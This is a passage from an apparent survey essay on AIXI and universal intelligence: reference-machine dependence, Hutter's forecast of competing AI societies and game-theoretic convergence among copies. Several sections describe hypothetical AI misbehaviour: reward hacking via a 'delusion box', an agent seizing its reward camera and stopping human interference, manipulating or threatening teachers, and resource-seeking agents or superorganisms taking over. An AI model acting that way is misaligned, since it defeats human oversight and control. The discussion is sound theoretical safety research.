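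Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no protection against this. They take an arbitrary computable policy and construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, the agent gets zero reward forever, which they call hell. Some reference machines give this environment so much weight that AIXI obeys the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. AIXI never learns that the threat is false, because the normal environment and the threatening one look the same as long as it obeys. If the policy correctly predicts only every third bit of a sequence, AIXI will be right only a third of the time, while coin flips would be right half the time.

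The score is just as easy to manipulate. Suppose an environment gives the agent no reward forever if its first action is the one AIXI would choose, and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. With that machine, AIXI's Υ score is at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also show that an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score on a suitable machine. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

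An upper limit still exists, because every version of Υ has a maximum below 1, and AIXI reaches it if it uses the same reference machine as the score. But no single agent scores highest on every version anymore. How much room there is above humans, which Hutter asks, also depends on the choice of machine. He assumes that human minds are computable, so on some reference machine any given person would score almost as high as AIXI.

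### Attempts to fix the choice

These machines are contrived, so an obvious response is to allow only natural ones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions choosing the universal machine with the fewest internal states. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a practical test based on programs sampled from a simple machine. Minor changes to the machine left the results qualitatively the same, but the researchers had tried only one basic design.

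Nobody has found a convincing general criterion for choosing the machine. Requiring short compilers between it and a standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen. This requirement may not exclude many bad machines either. With Leike and Hutter's threat set so that AIXI obeys a given policy whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, the bad machine needs only a 10-bit compiler to run the ordinary machine's programs. The compiler in the other direction is longer, but its length depends mainly on the length of the policy, which can be very simple. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the calculation has no stable solution.

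Recent work on prediction gives only limited help with the choice of machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one machine and use interpreters for their preferred languages. This would make scores comparable, but agreement alone wouldn't make the top-scoring agent objectively the most intelligent. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that averaging over all machines leads back to the same class of weightings, so averaging doesn't remove the choice. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor trained with one machine's weights keeps a performance guarantee under another's, but the weights can differ by a factor of up to 4ᶜ, which is about a million for *c* = 10.

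Another approach is to change the agent by adding exploration, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were the real one. Such an agent would sometimes defy the threat and discover that it was empty, but if the threat were real, the agent would end up in hell. Leike and Hutter warn that guaranteed learning in all environments can require the agent to explore even when it expects to lose a great deal of reward by doing so. Exploration also doesn't make the score any less dependent on the machine.

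Some researchers would replace the score. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, treats environments as voters, each of which prefers the agent that earns more reward in it. This removes the weights, but someone must still choose which infinite groups of voters count as winning, and unless the rule lets one environment decide every comparison, that choice cannot be written down explicitly. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, attributes the problem to treating software as separate from the hardware that interprets it. He derives an upper bound for systems that are part of their environment, where the best learner chooses the least specific policy that fits its examples. Instead of relying on a reference machine, he uses a fixed set of statements that a system can physically express and assumes that all tasks are equally likely.

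Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from sources of interest and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. The data would then largely replace the simplicity weights, and the resulting system would be good at problems like those in the data. Such a system may be more useful than one with a high average over all computable environments, but its performance would not measure intelligence independently of what people care about.

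## What a society of such agents would value and how it would behave

People would choose the goals of the first AIs. Hutter expects them to try many goals, such as surviving, learning as much as possible or turning matter into computronium, and then to lose control once AIs build further AIs. He argues that competition would then determine which goals survive, so some features of the society would be predictable whatever goals it started with.

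### How competition could replace the original goals

Hutter's argument has five steps:

1. The agents in a virtual world have different goals.
2. They quickly use up whatever computing power exists, so it is always scarce.
3. Agents whose goal is to acquire computing power get more of it than the others.
4. Agents with more computing power spread, and the others die out.
5. Soon the society consists mainly of agents whose goal is to compete for resources.

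A small reproductive advantage would be enough for one kind of agent to dominate the population. If 1% of the agents sought computing power for its own sake and left 20% more successors per generation than the others, they would outnumber all other agents after 26 generations and make up 99% of the population after 51.

Hutter thinks agents would limit their hostility when this served their own interests, much as economic competition has mostly replaced war because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. He therefore doesn't expect constant war. The virtual world would be neither heaven nor hell, since the winners would enjoy fighting over resources and the losers would hate it.

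Hutter restricts the argument to societies of free, interacting agents. A single world government might replace competition with collaboration if it could quickly eliminate violators, but this might require agents to give up their privacy and much of their freedom. A society might also produce only conforming individuals, sacrificing their creativity. Hutter compares such societies to ant hills and flocks of sheep and suggests treating each as a single organism. Or a virtual world might have only one inhabitant from the start. He thinks these worlds could be more peaceful, but sets them aside.

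Hutter gives too little attention to the possibility of a single inhabitant. If one line of self-improving machines, of the kind Good described, gets far enough ahead, it could take most of the computing power before selection among many competitors has time to take effect.

The claim that resource-seekers outcompete everyone else is also weaker than it looks. An agent that wants to prove theorems needs computing power too, so it has good reason to acquire as much as it can and leave most of the theorems for later. It falls behind a pure resource-seeker only by the resources it uses for mathematics before then, and if it uses almost none, selection hardly affects it. Competition would then favour patience and skill at acquiring resources, but agents could keep very different final goals. The society might look as competitive as Hutter predicts and still use its computers for something quite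 different once competition eased.

### Whether agents could pass on their values

Selection also requires a supply of agents with different goals. But an AI with a goal has a reason to build successors that share it, because successors with other goals might work against it. Chalmers considered this as a way to preserve values from human-level AI to superintelligence, though he warned that it could go wrong in many ways. Under Hutter's argument, even a few failures might matter. If one designer in a million accidentally creates a successor that wants only resources, and that successor has a lasting advantage, its descendants could eventually take over.

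Chalmers also contrasted two views of how intelligence relates to values. Hume's view is usually taken to be that intelligence places little restriction on what an agent ultimately wants, while Kant's is that rationality supports some values, so sufficiently intelligent agents might become moral whatever goals their designers gave them. Hutter's first step is closer to Hume, since he assumes that intelligent agents can have many different goals. If Kant was right, the most intelligent agents might agree to restrain the competition. But less rational agents could still spread in the meantime, so their agreement would help only if the moral agents were powerful enough to stop them.

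A 2010 argument by Carl Shulman affects Hutter's picture more directly. Shulman argued that competition among emulated human brains that can copy themselves could favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. If all the copies want the same thing to happen in the world, none of them cares which copy owns the computers. A copy could accept being switched off if that served their shared goal better, and the group would waste little on internal conflict.

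Such a group would avoid selection among its own members as long as its copies stayed loyal, but it would still compete with other groups. Shulman thought superorganisms might make global coordination easier but also increase the risk that superorganisms would override human values. If one of them won this competition, the result would be close to the exception Hutter allows, a world with a single inhabitant, even though he expects competition to preserve a society of many.

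### From resource-seekers to AIXIs

Hutter argues that competition would also make the agents more intelligent. He concludes that a virtual world with ever more computing power per agent should converge to a society of AIXIs, or more precisely, of agents that approximate AIXI as closely as their computing power allows. He reaches the same conclusion by assuming an intelligence singularity and accepting that AIXI is the most intelligent agent.

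Selection rewards success in the environments agents live in, while universal intelligence averages performance over all computable environments. An agent that excels at winning computing power in one virtual world could defeat a more versatile agent that spends part of its resources on abilities it never needs. Hutter's own examples support this objection. He notes that bacteria survive and replicate very well without being intelligent, and that more intelligent humans now tend to have fewer children. A changing society full of clever rivals would probably favour versatility more than a stable one would, but this is a weaker claim than convergence to AIXI.

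Maximising reward is also different from wanting resources, because AIXI's reward could represent any goal. Hutter asks who would provide the rewards, and how, but doesn't settle the question. Evolution gave animals pleasure and pain, which roughly track what helped their ancestors reproduce. Selection in a virtual world might similarly favour agents with a built-in reward for acquiring computing power. Maximising reward would then mean acquiring computing power, which would connect the two halves of Hutter's argument, but the reward would be part of the agent's design instead of a signal from outside.

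### Hutter's questions about AIXI

If the society consisted of AIXIs, mathematicians could study it before it existed. Hutter lists about a dozen questions about how AIXI would behave and offers informal guesses for some of them. He thinks AIXI would probably trust a teacher, improve itself, and copy itself if it believed the copies would serve its goals. He doesn't guess whether it would be friendly or a psychopath, or whether immortality would make it lazy. Later theory has partially answered several of the other questions.

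Hutter thought AIXI would probably not take drugs, meaning hack its own reward, because the drugs would kill it and its total reward would be small. This argument applies only to drugs that kill. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, including its reward. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would use the box to give itself the maximum reward. It would then behave much like an agent that only wants to survive, because its remaining concern would be to keep receiving that reward. An agent that seeks knowledge would avoid the box, since it would learn nothing from invented observations.

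Hutter thought such an agent would probably manipulate or threaten its teachers. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne gave a more detailed argument in 2022. In their example, a box displays a number that measures how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. Two hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is the number the camera sees. The agent could test them by holding a paper with a higher number in front of the camera. If its reward rose, it would have a reason to take control of the camera and stop anyone from interfering. The argument assumes that the agent can run such a test without giving up much reward and has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.

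**Would it kill itself?** Hutter thought this depended on its upbringing. An agent raised to believe in heaven, in the sense of maximum reward forever, would kill itself, while one raised to believe in hell would not. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter found in 2016 that the answer also depends on the range of the rewards. They treated death as the end of all observations, which counts as a reward of zero from then on. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, nothing is worse than death, but if someone subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they lie between −1 and 0, nothing is better. For an agent that can't die, subtracting the same amount from every reward would not change its choices.

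Hutter offered no guess about whether an agent in this society would need an extra reward for curiosity. AIXI explores without one, but it can stop if it wrongly expects exploring to bring permanently low reward. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, explain that such an agent may therefore never learn to act optimally in a world where a single wrong action can permanently reduce future reward. An extra reward for curiosity would help it learn but could also lead it into real danger.

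These answers mostly concern one agent and its surroundings, and they don't combine into a prediction about a society. An AIXI agent that controls its own reward might lose interest in its neighbours or seize their computers to protect itself.

### Why AIXI cannot consider another AIXI

A more basic problem is that AIXI cannot learn that it shares a world with another AIXI, whatever the evidence. Its hypotheses include only environments that are computable in the loose sense that a program can approximate their probabilities from below. AIXI itself is not computable even in this sense, so its hypotheses include no environment that contains another AIXI.

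This matters because of a theorem that the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993. They studied players who repeat the same game forever, start with beliefs about one another's strategies, update those beliefs by Bayes' rule and always choose what they expect to be best. If each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning they give positive probability to what the others actually do, the players learn to predict one another. Their behaviour then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Without a grain of truth, the theorem can't be used to predict how AIXIs would behave.

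An agent can't solve the problem by adding its rival's missing strategy to its list of hypotheses, because doing so changes its beliefs and may therefore change its own best strategy. The rival must then add this new strategy, which may change the rival's behaviour, and so on. The agents need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

Leike and colleagues construct such a set with a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers they could not compute themselves. A reflective oracle indicates whether a program outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number *p*, even if that program consults the same oracle.

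A reflective oracle can avoid self-referential paradoxes by answering at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the query. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any definite answer would be wrong, but if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the answer is consistent. Agents with access to the oracle can predict one another in the same way, without an endless regress of predictions about predictions.

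The resulting set contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate their answers as closely as anyone likes, although it can't determine how close its current approximation is.

### What the agents converge to

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, prove two results about agents that share such an oracle. In a known game that repeats forever, agents that simply maximise expected reward eventually behave almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Players who care almost entirely about the current round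 end up choosing heads and tails about equally often, even though neither tried to be random.

The other result covers unknown games, where the agents have to learn the rules and may not know at first that other agents exist. Its proof relies on the random exploration of Thompson sampling. The probability that each agent is playing an almost optimal response approaches 1, but the theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes.

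Without the additional exploration, a society of such agents could be stuck in almost any pattern of behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that in any environment, the agents can follow any deterministic strategies while each has beliefs that justify its own strategy and that its experience never contradicts. For example, each agent could keep to its strategy because it falsely believes that deviating would lead to hell.

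Even if the agents converge to a Nash equilibrium, their society may or may not be peaceful. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does. If the game repeats forever, permanent defection is still an equilibrium, but permanent cooperation can be one too.

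Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. Each round counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ between 0 and 1. Always cooperating is worth 3/(1 − γ) in total, while defecting immediately is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when γ ≥ 1/2, so the players can sustain cooperation if the next round counts at least half as much as this one.

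Leike and colleagues give a similar example with a small set of strategies, each of which cooperates until a certain round or until the opponent defects. Depending on their initial beliefs, both players either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever. Adding tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, would remove the grain of truth, because the best response would no longer belong to the set. The much larger set built with reflective oracles avoids this problem.

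Ordinary AIXIs have no reflective oracle, so these theorems describe modified versions of them. The agents must also share an oracle, an assumption Wyeth and colleagues admit is hard to justify. They suggest it might be more reasonable for members of a common culture. That could fit a virtual society whose agents descend from a few original programs, but competitors with separate origins would have no obvious reason to share an oracle.

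### Playing against a copy

The agents in these theorems treat their own choices as separate from the rest of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that also predict their own actions, using a single set of hypotheses about themselves and their surroundings. When such an agent chooses an action, it learns something about itself, and therefore about similar agents.

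Suppose one of these agents plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma above against its twin. It can't influence the twin, but it believes that the twin will make the same choice with probability *p*, whichever choice that is. If it cooperates, it expects a payoff of 3*p*. If it defects, it expects *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*.

| Probability that the twin matches | Expected reward for cooperating | Expected reward for defecting |
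|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

Cooperation is better when *p*, the probability that both players make the same choice, is above 5/7. The agent can be less confident than this that the other player is an exact copy. If a stranger would cooperate half the time, *p* exceeds 5/7 whenever the probability that the other player is a copy exceeds 3/7.

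This reasoning is controversial. It follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that gives the agent reason to expect the best outcome, while causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. If the twin will cooperate with some fixed probability *x*, defecting earns 1 + 4*x* on average and cooperating 3*x*, so a causal reasoner always defects. Two causal reasoners who are exact copies therefore get 1 each, while two evidential reasoners who know they are copies get 3 each.

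Agents may also have to learn that they are copies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* analyzes a repeated game in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents care only about the current round, so threats of later punishment don't affect their choices. Each agent initially believes that the other is either an identical copy or an independent agent with a randomly drawn strategy, and it cooperates once it thinks the other is probably a copy.

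Whether two identical agents cooperate depends on what they believed before they met. Suppose each initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is a copy of itself. Both start by defecting, and every matching move is evidence that they are the same. Once only a fifth of the possible strategies would have defected in every round so far, the probability reaches about 56%, and both start cooperating permanently. But if at least a quarter of the strategies would keep defecting forever, the evidence never becomes strong enough for them to cooperate.

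A preference for simple hypotheses helps cooperation here, because describing two copies of one agent takes roughly half as much information as describing two different agents. This favours an agent's belief that others are copies of itself, but it doesn't always make that belief probable enough for cooperation.

Copying an agent takes few resources in Hutter's virtual world, so copies should often meet. If the agents reason evidentially and can recognise their copies, each group of copies could avoid much of the conflict that he expects among individuals. Selection might even favour such groups, since members earn 3 each when they cooperate with one another, while mutual defectors earn 1 each. Competition would then be mainly between groups, as in Shulman's argument, but for a different reason. Shulman's copies want the same outcome, while two copies of AIXI each want reward for themselves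 and cooperate only because they expect to act alike.

The peace within a group would be fragile. Copies grow less alike as they have different experiences, and with the payoffs above, cooperation ends once they expect less than a 5/7 chance of making the same choice. An agent that only pretends to be a group member could earn 5 by defecting against a real member that cooperates. Cooperation must also benefit the copies. If two copies want the same processor and can gain nothing by sharing it, acting alike gives neither of them more computing power.
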